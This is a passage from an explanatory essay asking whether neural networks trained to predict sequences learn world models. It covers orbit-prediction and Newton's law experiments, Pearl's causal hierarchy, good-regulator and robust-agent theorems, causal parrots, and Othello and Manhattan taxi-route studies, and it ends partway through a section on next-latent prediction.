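If the network generalises from the state, the pairs that are close together for the oracle should also be close for the network, and the pairs that are far apart for the oracle should be far apart for the network. The test doesn't score accuracy on any one task, because several answers may be consistent with the examples.

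The orbit network did badly. It gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly identical ones. (The same paper reports weak results for networks trained on Othello games and on walks along a line.)

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on a planet. They supplied 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. They also trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems. They then ran *symbolic regression*, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five didn't contain the distance at all. The same search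 on the oracle's predictions found Newton's law every time.

Vafa concludes in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* that even for basic mechanics "there seems to be a long way to go". *Harvard and MIT Study*, from the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, goes further and treats a result of this kind as powerful evidence that today's AI models cannot understand the world.

The experiment shows that the network's predictions don't follow Newton's law, but the five formulas don't show that it holds five laws. All five samples came from one further-trained network. If its predictions follow no simple law, a search through sines, cosines and exponentials will return whatever formula happens to fit each sample's errors. The paper says only that the network extrapolates "as if" it held five laws.

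One might also object that the network could not have inferred a planet's mass from its positions, because the mass hardly affects the planet's path around a much heavier star. The oracle, by contrast, was given the masses. The researchers partly anticipated this objection. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet to remove the effect of its mass, and in the larger test they included two correct answers from every system. They also trained a second network on 10 million pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where both masses can be inferred from the positions. Its results were almost the same, and the formula search returned F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

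The rescaled forces make the failure more puzzling. They depend only on the direction of the Sun and on 1/r², both of which can be calculated from the planet's latest position. Someone who knew that position could learn the pattern from a few examples without knowing Newton's law, so the network may have failed because it had trouble with positions.

### A blurred map

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, examined the network that Vafa's team had released and traced part of the failure to the bins. The network represents each bin by a list of 768 numbers. These are random at the start of training, so the lists for neighbouring bins are no more alike than those for bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together. It had learned this only roughly. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the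 lists with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Without a good map, the network can't work out the distances it needs to calculate the force.

This diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. The probe covered only the network's first stage, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the network might store a better map in a non-linear form. The accurate forecasts would be hard to explain if the network had no better map anywhere.

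In smaller experiments on simple waves, they measured how the quality of the map depends on the number of bins V and the amount of training data D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to give an equally good map.

An alternative to bins is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that small errors built up as the network fed its own predictions back in, until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew off into space. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict from imperfect inputs. With that change, ordinary numbers gave better forecasts than bins at every amount of data they tried.

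### Long memory and short memory

Repairing the map was not enough to produce Newton's law. That also depended on how many past positions the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's law for a planet at position r relative to its star gives

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − GM r(t)/|r(t)|³ × Δt²

where M is the star's mass. The next position depends only on the last two, and earlier ones add nothing. Liu and colleagues therefore compared networks that could see different numbers of past positions, and used linear probes to look for the force and for the shape and orientation of the ellipse:

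| Past positions visible | Ellipse (R²) | Force (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | about 0.999 |

The network with the long memory had learned something close to Kepler's description, while the one with the short memory had learned something close to Newton's. The Keplerian network also forecast better over long stretches, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. As a rough calculation, if two successive positions are each off by one unit in random directions, the planet's apparent movement per step is off by about 1.4 units. If we ignore gravity, that error grows to about 70 units after 50 steps. A network that fits a curve through 100 positions can average out most of the noise.

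The ellipse predicted better but represented the mechanism less closely, as with the better-forecasting version of Pangu-Weather, so a training process that rewarded only accuracy would have selected it.

Calling the short-memory network Newtonian goes somewhat beyond the evidence, though. The equation above can be rearranged to give the force from three successive positions by addition and subtraction. If a network holds two positions and accurately predicts the third, the force can therefore be recovered almost directly from those positions, whatever rule the network used to make the prediction. Liu and colleagues also used only probes, and didn't alter the force inside the network to see whether the planet's predicted path changed to match.

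They speculate that a network with Newton's mechanism could handle situations unlike any in its training data. This particular network couldn't handle a heavier star, because every star in its training data had the same mass and two positions are not enough to reveal a different mass. It takes a third position to show how sharply the path bends.

### Is an ellipse a model?

Liu and colleagues describe their Keplerian networks as merely fitting curves, in effect memorising the training data. One can reply that an ellipse is itself a model of the orbit. Freeborn's account of understanding in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) supports this reply. He holds that a system understands a property of something if it has an internal model that captures real regularities and supports reliable prediction. A regularity is real if it compresses the data and predicts much better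 than chance. An ellipse reduces hundreds of positions to a few numbers and predicts hundreds more. Freeborn also holds that understanding comes in degrees, and that deep learning systems typically have it in fragments.

The theory of causal states strengthens the reply. If the star's mass is known, a planet's position and velocity within the plane of its orbit, two numbers each, determine its whole future in that plane. So do four other numbers, which give the ellipse's size, elongation and orientation and the planet's place on it. Each set determines the other, so both describe the same causal state, and a perfect predictor could store either.

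The reply shows that the long-memory network has a model, since the network tracks the hidden state, as premise 3 requires. But it doesn't show that good predictors contain a model of the *causes*. The difference matters when somebody changes the system. If a second heavy planet were added, for instance, we could calculate the new orbits from a force law, but with only an ellipse for each planet we would have to measure the orbits again.

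### Data that could not favour Newton

In these experiments, a network that discovered Newton's law would have predicted the data no better than one that discovered Kepler's, which limits what either side of the dispute can conclude. Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets and computed each orbit by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. Their pairs of comparable bodies and Liu's single planets also move on exact ellipses. The results show that learning to predict orbits need not lead a network to Newton's law when Kepler's works just as well. They can't show what would happen if the planets pulled one another noticeably off their ellipses, which would be a fairer test.

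Vafa and colleagues cite work by Pablo Lemos and others (2023), who recovered Newton's law of gravity from a network trained on orbital data. That network had more help, because Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into its design. It had to learn only how the force depends on mass and distance.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, gave a network less help. They used a transformer of almost the same size as Vafa's, kept the 7,000 bins, and trained some versions to output physical quantities as well as predict the next position. Training the network to output angular momentum improved its forecasts, even though it didn't use those outputs when forecasting. A planet's angular momentum stays constant for the same reason that it sweeps out equal areas in equal times, so this training drew on Kepler's laws as much as Newton's. They also found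 that estimating a physical quantity more accurately doesn't automatically make long forecasts more reliable. Similarly, *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) found that guiding a different kind of network with a conserved quantity learned from the data did not guarantee that the motion it generated conserved energy.

General-purpose language models are trained on text about Newton's work, but in 2025 that didn't help them much on this task. Vafa and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the missing values without saying that they were forces. Most answers were poor.

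A newer model that could run experiments did much better. In an example from *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, Claude Opus 4.7 had 16 rounds of experiments to work out how one particle attracts another. It correctly concluded that the force falls off as 1/r instead of Newton's 1/r², and identified which property of each particle sets the strength of the pull and which resists it. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often the model succeeds. It is also weak evidence about what training on orbits alone can teach, because the model already knew a great deal of physics and could choose what to test.

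## When correlations suffice and when causes are needed

A network trained on recorded orbits can't add a planet or swap the star to see what happens. Many good predictions don't need such experiments. Sailors expect a storm when a barometer's needle falls because low air pressure both lowers the needle and brings the storm, even though the needle itself doesn't cause storms. A predictor that relies on the needle tracks something real about the atmosphere's hidden state, but it doesn't have to represent what causes what.

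### One table, two causal diagrams

Suppose that a harbour keeps records for 100 days, with these invented results:

| | Storm | No storm |
|---|---|---|
| Needle falls | 24 | 6 |
| Needle steady | 7 | 63 |

Storms follow 80% of falls in the barometer but occur on only 10% of days when it is steady. A predictor that uses the barometer has an average log loss of 0.54 bits, compared with 0.89 bits for one that uses only the overall frequency of storms.

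Two opposite causal diagrams fit these records exactly:

- *The needle causes storms.* The needle falls with probability 0.30, and a fall produces a storm with probability 0.80. Multiplying gives 0.24, the share of days with both.
- *Storms make the needle fall.* A storm occurs with probability 0.31 and pulls the needle down with probability 24/31. Multiplying again gives 0.24.

The other three cells match too, so more records of the same kind wouldn't favour either diagram. Suppose that someone pushes the needle down every morning. The first diagram implies storms on 80% of days. The second still implies storms on 31% of days, because the weather no longer determines the needle's position. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the probability of a storm under this intervention as P(storm | do(needle down)), to distinguish it from P(storm | needle down), which is 80% in both diagrams.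 To calculate it, one removes the influences that normally determine the needle's position and leaves the rest of the diagram unchanged.

The needle moves before the storm arrives, which counts against the second diagram. But a third diagram, in which air pressure drives both the needle and the storm, also fits the table and gives the same 31%.

If someone pushed the needle down every day, a predictor trained on the old records would keep forecasting storms with 80% confidence. Its loss would be 1.70 bits, nearly twice what it would be if it ignored the barometer. A sailor needs only the correlation as long as nobody touches the needle.

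### Hempel's symmetry claim

If prediction and explanation were the same thing, anyone who could predict an event well could also identify its causes. The philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948) that the two have the same logical form. Both involve deducing an event from general laws and particular conditions, as when an astronomer deduces an eclipse from the laws of motion and the positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. The deduction is a prediction if made before the event and an explanation if made afterwards.

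The barometer is a standard counterexample, because a sharp fall in its reading wouldn't explain a storm even if a storm always followed. Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole is another. When the Sun is 45° above the horizon, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. One can deduce the height from the shadow just as easily, but the shadow doesn't explain the height. Sawing the pole in half would shorten the shadow, whereas blocking part of the shadow wouldn't affect the pole.

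Michael Scriven offered a counterexample in the other direction, an event that can be explained but not predicted. Paresis, a form of brain damage, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, so syphilis seems to explain it. But most people with untreated syphilis never develop paresis, so a doctor can't predict that a particular patient will. Hempel replied that syphilis is only part of the explanation. He continued to defend the claim that any adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but he was less sure that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The argument about language models depends on the second claim.

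### Pearl's three levels

Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions about a process into three levels:

- *Association* concerns what one observation reveals about another. For example, a customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
- *Intervention* concerns the effects of acting. In *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), the example is someone asking whether taking an aspirin will cure their headache.
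- *Counterfactuals* concern what would have happened if things had gone differently, such as whether the headache would have cleared without the aspirin.

A model that can answer questions at one level can also answer those below it, but the reverse is not true in general, as *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) notes. The harbour's records show this for the first two levels. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that, without further assumptions, facts about association never fully determine the effects of interventions.

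Similarly, experiments don't always settle questions at the third level, about what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in a large trial, half of all headaches clear within an hour, with or without aspirin. Aspirin might do nothing, or it might cure every headache that would have lasted and prolong every headache that would have cleared. Both accounts predict the same trial results. But if someone took an aspirin and their headache cleared, it would have cleared anyway on the first account and would have lasted on the second.

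Background knowledge can fill these gaps. Suppose the harbour also recorded air pressure, and we knew that nothing else affected both the needle and storms. We could then compare days with equal pressure, some when the needle stuck and some when it moved freely. If storms were equally common on both, the needle would have no effect on them. But we couldn't learn from the records that pressure is the only common cause.

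Despite their name, causal states belong entirely to the first level, and all three barometer diagrams imply the same causal states. Evidence that a model tracks the causal state therefore does not by itself show that it models the causes.

### The good regulator theorem

One source of support is the study of control. A thermostat is a *regulator*, a device that responds to disturbances to steer an outcome. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) announced a proof that good regulators must model the systems they regulate. They concluded that a brain must model its surroundings insofar as it succeeds in keeping its owner alive.

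In their set-up, the system is in some state S, the regulator gives a response R, and S and R together determine an outcome Z. A good regulator minimises the entropy of Z, so that the outcome varies as little as possible. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators always gives the same response to the same state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

Conant and Ashby's proof starts with a regulator that sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the original regulator was not the best. If both responses lead to the same outcome, choosing between them at random does no harm, but Conant and Ashby exclude it as unnecessary complexity.

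*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* works through an example with three equally likely states. A regulator that chooses its action at random in one of those states produces one outcome five times in six and another once in six, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the action that leads to the more common outcome, the entropy would be zero.

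This is much less than the title suggests. The function h can be constant, so a regulator that does the same thing whatever happens can count as a "model". Conant and Ashby also assumed that the regulator observes the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to infer. And low entropy is an odd standard of success, since a thermostat that reliably kept a room at 350 °F would meet it.

John Wentworth repaired the theorem in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) by adding a need for memory. His regulator receives some data, stores a summary, and only later receives further data that determine which decision it faces. He proves that the summary must amount to a belief state under four conditions:

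1. The regulator makes the best possible decisions.
2. The information arrives in at least two batches.
3. Storage is costly, so the regulator keeps as little as it can.
4. The later data can pose a wide enough range of problems that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different choices in at least one of them.

A forecaster with limited memory is in roughly the position of a doctor writing short handover notes for the night shift. If two patients' records imply different chances of liver failure, their notes must differ, because some question during the night will have different best answers for them. If the records imply the same chances for everything that could matter, distinguishing the patients wastes space.

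A language model processing a long document meets the second and fourth conditions fairly well, because nobody can tell from the first page which details will matter on the last. Whether it meets the third is less clear, since a transformer can look back at the earlier text. Even if all four conditions hold, having a belief about the present state does not mean knowing what would change it.

A newer version of the theorem, in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* by Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), drops most of these conditions. They prove that, in a deterministic setting, an observer can interpret any successful regulator as holding beliefs about its environment and updating them. The observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. This accounts for simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model, but it makes "having a model" a much weaker claim.

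### Predictors that stay accurate when conditions change

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions a predictor learned from and those in which people use it. A finger on the barometer is one example. Another would occur if a hospital started giving all its liver patients a drug that lowers ammonia, so that "liver disease" in a report no longer pointed to "elevated". AI weather models face a shift when a cyclone is stronger than any in their training data, and networks that read X-rays face one when a new hospital starts using them. Some shifts change only how common things are, while others break the link between a sign and what it used to indicate.

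Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that anything able to cope with enough of these shifts must have learned the causes. They call the decision-maker an agent, but their theorem assumes that its decisions don't affect the environment. The theorem therefore covers ordinary prediction, such as classifying a picture or forecasting a number, as long as the predictor stays accurate under the shifts. This requirement is demanding because the shifts include every way of fixing or altering each relevant variable separately, including hidden variables, and every random mixture of such changes. However, the predictor may be told which shift has occurred.

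The proof recovers the causal model by watching when decisions flip. Imagine a skipper for whom staying in port costs 1 and sailing into a storm costs 4, so that it is best to stay when the chance of a storm is above 1/4. An experimenter with magical powers always pushes the needle down. With probability q she then leaves the weather alone, and otherwise she prevents any storm. The skipper knows q but not which of the two she did. The chance of a storm is

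q × P(storm | do(needle down))

At q = 0 the skipper should sail, but above some value of q it is better to stay. That value is 0.25/0.80, or about 0.31, if needles cause storms, and 0.25/0.31, or about 0.81, if they don't. We can therefore tell from the skipper's choices which causal diagram they fit. Repeating this with other interventions gives the direction and strength of every causal link that bears on the decision, including links between variables the skipper never sees.

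Few real predictors make the best decision every time. Richens and Everitt show that if performance falls slightly short of the best, the recovered model is slightly wrong, and its error grows in proportion to the shortfall. The model may miss weak causal links. The theorem also has rare exceptions. For instance, if a variable changes only how widely an outcome varies, and the best decision depends only on the outcome's average, no choice will reveal that variable.

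This is the best mathematical support for the strongest conclusion, that actual good predictors contain a model of the causes, but it applies only to predictors that stay good when conditions change. Low loss on the training data doesn't guarantee that. No learning method can work out from the harbour's records alone what a finger on the needle would do, so none can guarantee good forecasts once someone puts one there. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that a system can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine. Their result also concerns only the information in a predictor's answers, not how the predictor stores them. A vast table listing the right decision for every shift in conditions would qualify, much as Block's lookup table qualified as a perfect predictor.

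### Agents that reach distant goals

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that a machine could behave intelligently by reacting to its surroundings without representing them, because the world is its own best model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a limit to this approach. They study agents that, unlike the skipper, change their environment by acting. If such an agent can reach a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its choices contain enough information to work out how likely each action is to produce each result.

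In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7. Before pushing the door ten times, the robot presses one of two buttons. The first commits it to opening the door at most k times, and the second to opening it more than k times. It should press the second button if k is 6, because the chance of more than six openings is 65%, and the first if k is 7, because the chance of seven or fewer is 62%. The switch at 7 shows that the robot's choices reflect a probability of about 0.7.

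More pushes give a finer estimate. If P is the true probability, n the largest number of steps in the goals the agent can handle, and δ its maximum failure rate compared with the best possible agent, then

error in the recovered probability ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

With P = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 100 steps and 0.02 for goals of 1,000.

The theorem does not apply to agents whose goals must be achieved immediately after their first action. A robot that has to get through one of two doors on the first push needs to know which door is more likely to open, but not how likely either is to open. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover anything useful about the individual probabilities from such an agent's choices.

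A language model that has only been pretrained is in neither group. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it takes no actions in the world its text describes. It also differs from the robot at the two doors, which only has to make the right choice, because a low log loss requires accurate probabilities. But those probabilities are about text, and the theorem doesn't establish what they reveal about the world the text describes.

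The result also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to less capable agents and to agents that see only part of the state. The bets in the proof are close to direct questions about the probabilities, so it is not very surprising that the answers contain them. But in an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

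An agent covered by the theorem knows what its own actions do, which puts it on Pearl's second level for those actions. It doesn't need to know which of two correlated variables causes the other, but the skipper who copes with every shift does. Coping with new conditions therefore takes more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in familiar ones.

In practice, better performance isn't always a sign of a better world model. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, trained a language model to predict what it would observe after each action in simulated household tasks. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 11% to 37%. When they trained it on the wrong observations, taken from other moments in the data, it became far worse at predicting but still succeeded 35% of the time. Even random rewards raised the rate to 30%. The training seems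 to have helped mainly by making the model consider more options and get stuck in loops less often. These results don't contradict the theorem, because the agents were far from mastering a wide range of long tasks.

### Learning about causes from text

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Parrots* that a system trained only to predict text can learn causal facts by reading statements of them, even though Pearl's levels seem to imply that it could never learn what interventions do, however much it reads. For example, one can learn that altitude affects temperature by taking measurements on many mountains and working out which way the influence runs, or by reading an encyclopedia article that states it. The article is only more observational data to the reader, but it reports a fact about causes.

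Text records the results of many interventions, because people experiment constantly and write down what happened. If a trial report says that doctors gave patients a drug and the patients' ammonia levels then "fell", a language model has a low loss on that last word only if it gives a high probability to the drug's real effect. The tokens it has to predict therefore include answers to questions about interventions, the second level of Pearl's hierarchy. But text also contains false claims, and researchers are more likely to publish a trial that worked, so the best predictor of text matches what people write about causes, including their mistakes.

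Zečević and colleagues don't think this amounts to causal understanding. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training data already contained the relevant facts, and call them "causal parrots". In their tests, GPT-3 correctly answered only 9 of 20 simple questions of the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?" The newer GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but an earlier version of the study was already online and may have been in its training data.

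Another of their results is harder to explain as parroting. GPT-4 correctly answered all six questions about causal chains between invented things called quab, blaong and wahrg. Nobody had written about what causes quab, so the model can't have recited the answers. It may have learned a general pattern for chaining statements together, which is more than repetition but less than knowing how any real process works. The conjecture is hard to test, as its proposers admit, because one would have to identify the causal facts in an enormous body of training text.

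A passive reader might also learn how to find causes, not just what other people have found. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that systems trained only on records of others' behaviour could learn to experiment for themselves when given the chance, especially if the records included explanations. Learning by acting can still be much more effective, and the study does not establish how well the result applies beyond its simplified settings. More recently, Claude Opus 4.7 discovered an unfamiliar force law by experimenting, although it may have learned some of that skill through reinforcement learning.

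Richens and Everitt's theorem lets experiments address the parrot dispute, because its proof holds whether a system learned by reading or by acting. A language model that forecast well under every change described to it, including combinations nobody had written about, would have to contain a causal model.

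## What predictors of game moves, routes and text learn about the world

With board games and street maps, researchers can calculate the hidden state exactly after every token, then check whether a network that has seen only the tokens keeps track of it. They can't do this for a language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody can write down the full state of the world the text describes or test the model against every change to it. Experiments on games and routes directly test two premises of the argument: that using the traces a process leaves in the data means tracking the state of that process, and that training finds a solution that does this.

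### The octopus on the cable

The best-known sceptical argument predates most of these tests. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, distinguish *form*, the marks or sounds of language, from *meaning*, the link between those forms and something outside language. They argue that a system can't learn meaning from form alone, however much text it is trained on.

In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers on separate desert islands chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and never sees the islands, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns and learns to predict one islander's replies with great accuracy. Then it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place. It handles small talk well, and when the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, "Cool idea, great job!"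 is an adequate reply. But when a bear chases her and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give her any useful help. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea to continue.

The octopus story contains a forecast and a claim about reference. The forecast, that the octopus's replies will eventually go wrong, now looks weak because chatbots answer the bear question sensibly, although they have read far more than two islanders' messages and have also had further training. The claim about reference is that the octopus couldn't pick out a coconut from a row of objects. That could be true even of a system that had learned exactly how coconuts relate to ropes, weights and catapults. Such a system would still have a model by Craik's definition, which only requires a model to share the structure of what it models.

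Bender and Koller also imagine a system that reads all the Java code on GitHub and then has to predict a program's output. They think it would fail, because code doesn't include the results of running it. Colleagues objected that the code includes tests, which specify the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accept this, but they count the tests as information beyond form and say a learner could use them only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. That seems too strict, because a next-token predictor has to predict the tests along with everything else, just as it has to predict the results in a medical trial report.

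### A board recovered from a list of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A game record lists only the square chosen at each move, so a reader has to work through the whole game to know which discs are black.

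Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT on such records. The training data included neither the rules nor a description of the board, so each of the 60 playable squares was just an arbitrary token. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Simple memorisation does not explain this accuracy, because a network trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

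The researchers then tried to read the board from the network's activity. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A more powerful probe got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, compared with about 26% when the same kind of probe was used on an untrained network. To test whether the network used this board, they altered its activity until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The method also worked on boards that no legal game could produce, averaging 0.06 errors, which is hard to explain unless the network calculates legal moves from something like a board.

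Because the probe had to be powerful, it might have computed some of the board layout itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by finding that the network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. The players alternate, so a black disc is "mine" at one move and "yours" at the next. A linear probe trained to detect black discs therefore fails, but one trained to detect "mine" and "yours" classified 99.6% of squares correctly. The researchers could also change which player the network recorded as a disc's owner by adding a fixed pattern to the network's activity. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5,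 and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

Othello-GPT can sometimes predict legal moves without first working out the full board. From about halfway through a game, it often computes the correct moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal representation of the board is complete. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules are enough by then, because few squares are empty and most of those are legal. Editing the board representation late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, so the network seems to use both methods in parallel.

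### A bag of heuristics

According to *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report posted on LessWrong, the network works out the state of the board using many small rules that each apply to one part of it. One rule is roughly that if somebody plays A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule goes wrong when B4 or C4 has a different owner, and later layers correct the mistake. Some neurons respond mainly to how many moves have passed, which helps because corner squares are never legal in the first few moves. To choose moves, the network uses neurons that detect particular arrangements of discs. About 91% of the 1,036 arrangements that can make a move legal had neurons that detected them reliably.

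According to the report, the network probably has only a collection of independent heuristics, though the report doesn't rule out a neater algorithm as well. The heuristics in the first half of the process work out the state of the board, which the network then uses to choose its moves, so the network does find the state, even if its method is messy. Some researchers nonetheless treat the reliance on heuristics as evidence against a world model.

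Commenters on the post added that the network may not have a neater method available. The obvious one, updating the board one move at a time, can take 60 steps, and the network has only eight layers. The network also can't use the finished board from one move as the starting point for the next. Many local rules running in parallel may be close to the best that a network of this design can do.

The heuristics count against a fuller world model, one that also represents how the state changes. A person who knows the rule for trapping discs can apply it to a board of any size, but a network with separate rules for separate squares probably couldn't apply them to a board of a different size.

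### Boards that allow the same moves

In their study of simulated orbits, Vafa and colleagues also trained five kinds of network on 20 million games of Othello. The networks' top predictions were legal moves between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time. For the inductive bias probe, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the networks a little further to predict the labels. The same moves played in different orders can lead to the same board, and a network that generalises from the board should give those orders the same label.

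The transformer trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is ideal. A transformer with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves therefore did not make the network more likely to generalise from the board.

However, it was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same moves (0.46) than when they allowed different ones (0.63). One would expect this if the transformer doesn't distinguish two histories until they call for different predictions. When players choose at random among the legal moves, the correct predictions differ only once the two boards allow different moves.

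A simpler experiment supports this explanation. It used the moves of a walker who could step left, step right or stay put on a line of up to five positions. The networks' top predictions were all legal, but the networks generalised less well from the walker's position as the line got longer. Only the two end positions restrict the next move, and the networks tended to confuse positions that allow the same moves. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike, while an LSTM, a recurrent network that can't look back at earlier inputs, scored 0.78.

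The same study also found evidence that the networks had learned a good deal about the board. After further training to identify which colour had more discs, the transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not first learned to predict moves. This task requires only a rough picture of the board, whereas the random-label task requires an exact one. Another network, trained further to output the whole board, often produced one with some squares wrong but the same legal moves as the real board. These results suggest that next-move training produces a detailed but uneven picture of the board, most reliable where it affects the next move.

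### Manhattan from taxi directions

Choosing legal moves is a weak test of whether a network tracks the state of the game. In an earlier study, Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and gives each of the seven columns a probability of 1/7 at every turn still makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A predictor that is almost always right may therefore have recovered almost none of the state, although one that is exactly right about every legal move must have recovered all of it.

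Their main experiment used journeys between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, on a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions. One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from nearly shortest routes and a third from random wandering. The training data included no map. All three chose legal turns almost 100% of the time, and the one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

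The researchers then looked at pairs of journeys that had reached the same intersection by different routes and had the same destination. The same onward directions are possible in both cases, so a network with a coherent map should allow the same ones. They also tested detours, by sometimes replacing the network's choice with a random legal turn:

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same place treated alike (ideal: 1) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 1% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% replaced |
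|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 0% |
| Nearly shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 74% |

The first network apparently recovered from hardly any detours. Its training routes average about 38 turns, so if the test routes are similar, about 68% of them would contain no detour when 1% of turns are replaced. Nearly the same share of routes stayed valid. Yet a probe could find the taxi's location in the network's activity 91% of the time, so a successful probe does not guarantee that a network can handle detours.

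The third network coped well with detours, although people often summarise this study by saying that detours broke the model. The researchers used the same network's routes to draw a map of Manhattan, and the result was impossible, with flyovers and streets that were labelled north-west but ran east. Random errors don't explain this, because adding them at the same rate to correct routes produced a map much closer to the real city. A network can therefore handle detours well even though its routes fit no possible street plan.

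The tests are a partly unfair measure of the networks trained on efficient routes. A driver who always takes the shortest route never makes a turn that lengthens the trip, so a perfect predictor of that driver would give such turns a probability of zero. The theorem about causal states also doesn't cover pasts that never occur, such as a shortest route with a detour in it. These failures weaken the inference from good prediction to a map that could be used for other purposes, but they don't contradict the claim that a perfect predictor must track the state.

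The same tests gave a similar result for Othello. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on championship games, which people played to win. It did badly on the tests of board tracking and failed immediately after forced detours, whereas the network trained on random games did well on both. Networks may learn more from random data because it covers parts of the world that purposeful players and drivers avoid. But the random datasets were also much larger. There were 20 million random games and about 140,000 championship games, and the wandering taxi had more than 30 times as many training routes as the one that took shortest routes. The experiments don't separate the effect of coverage from the effect of the amount of data.

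### Training a network to predict its own next state

If a transformer merges states because it can always reread the past, developers could train it to rely on a summary. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, do this by adding a small second network during training. It receives the transformer's internal state h at one moment and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's next internal state:

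h(t), token(t + 1) → h(t + 1)

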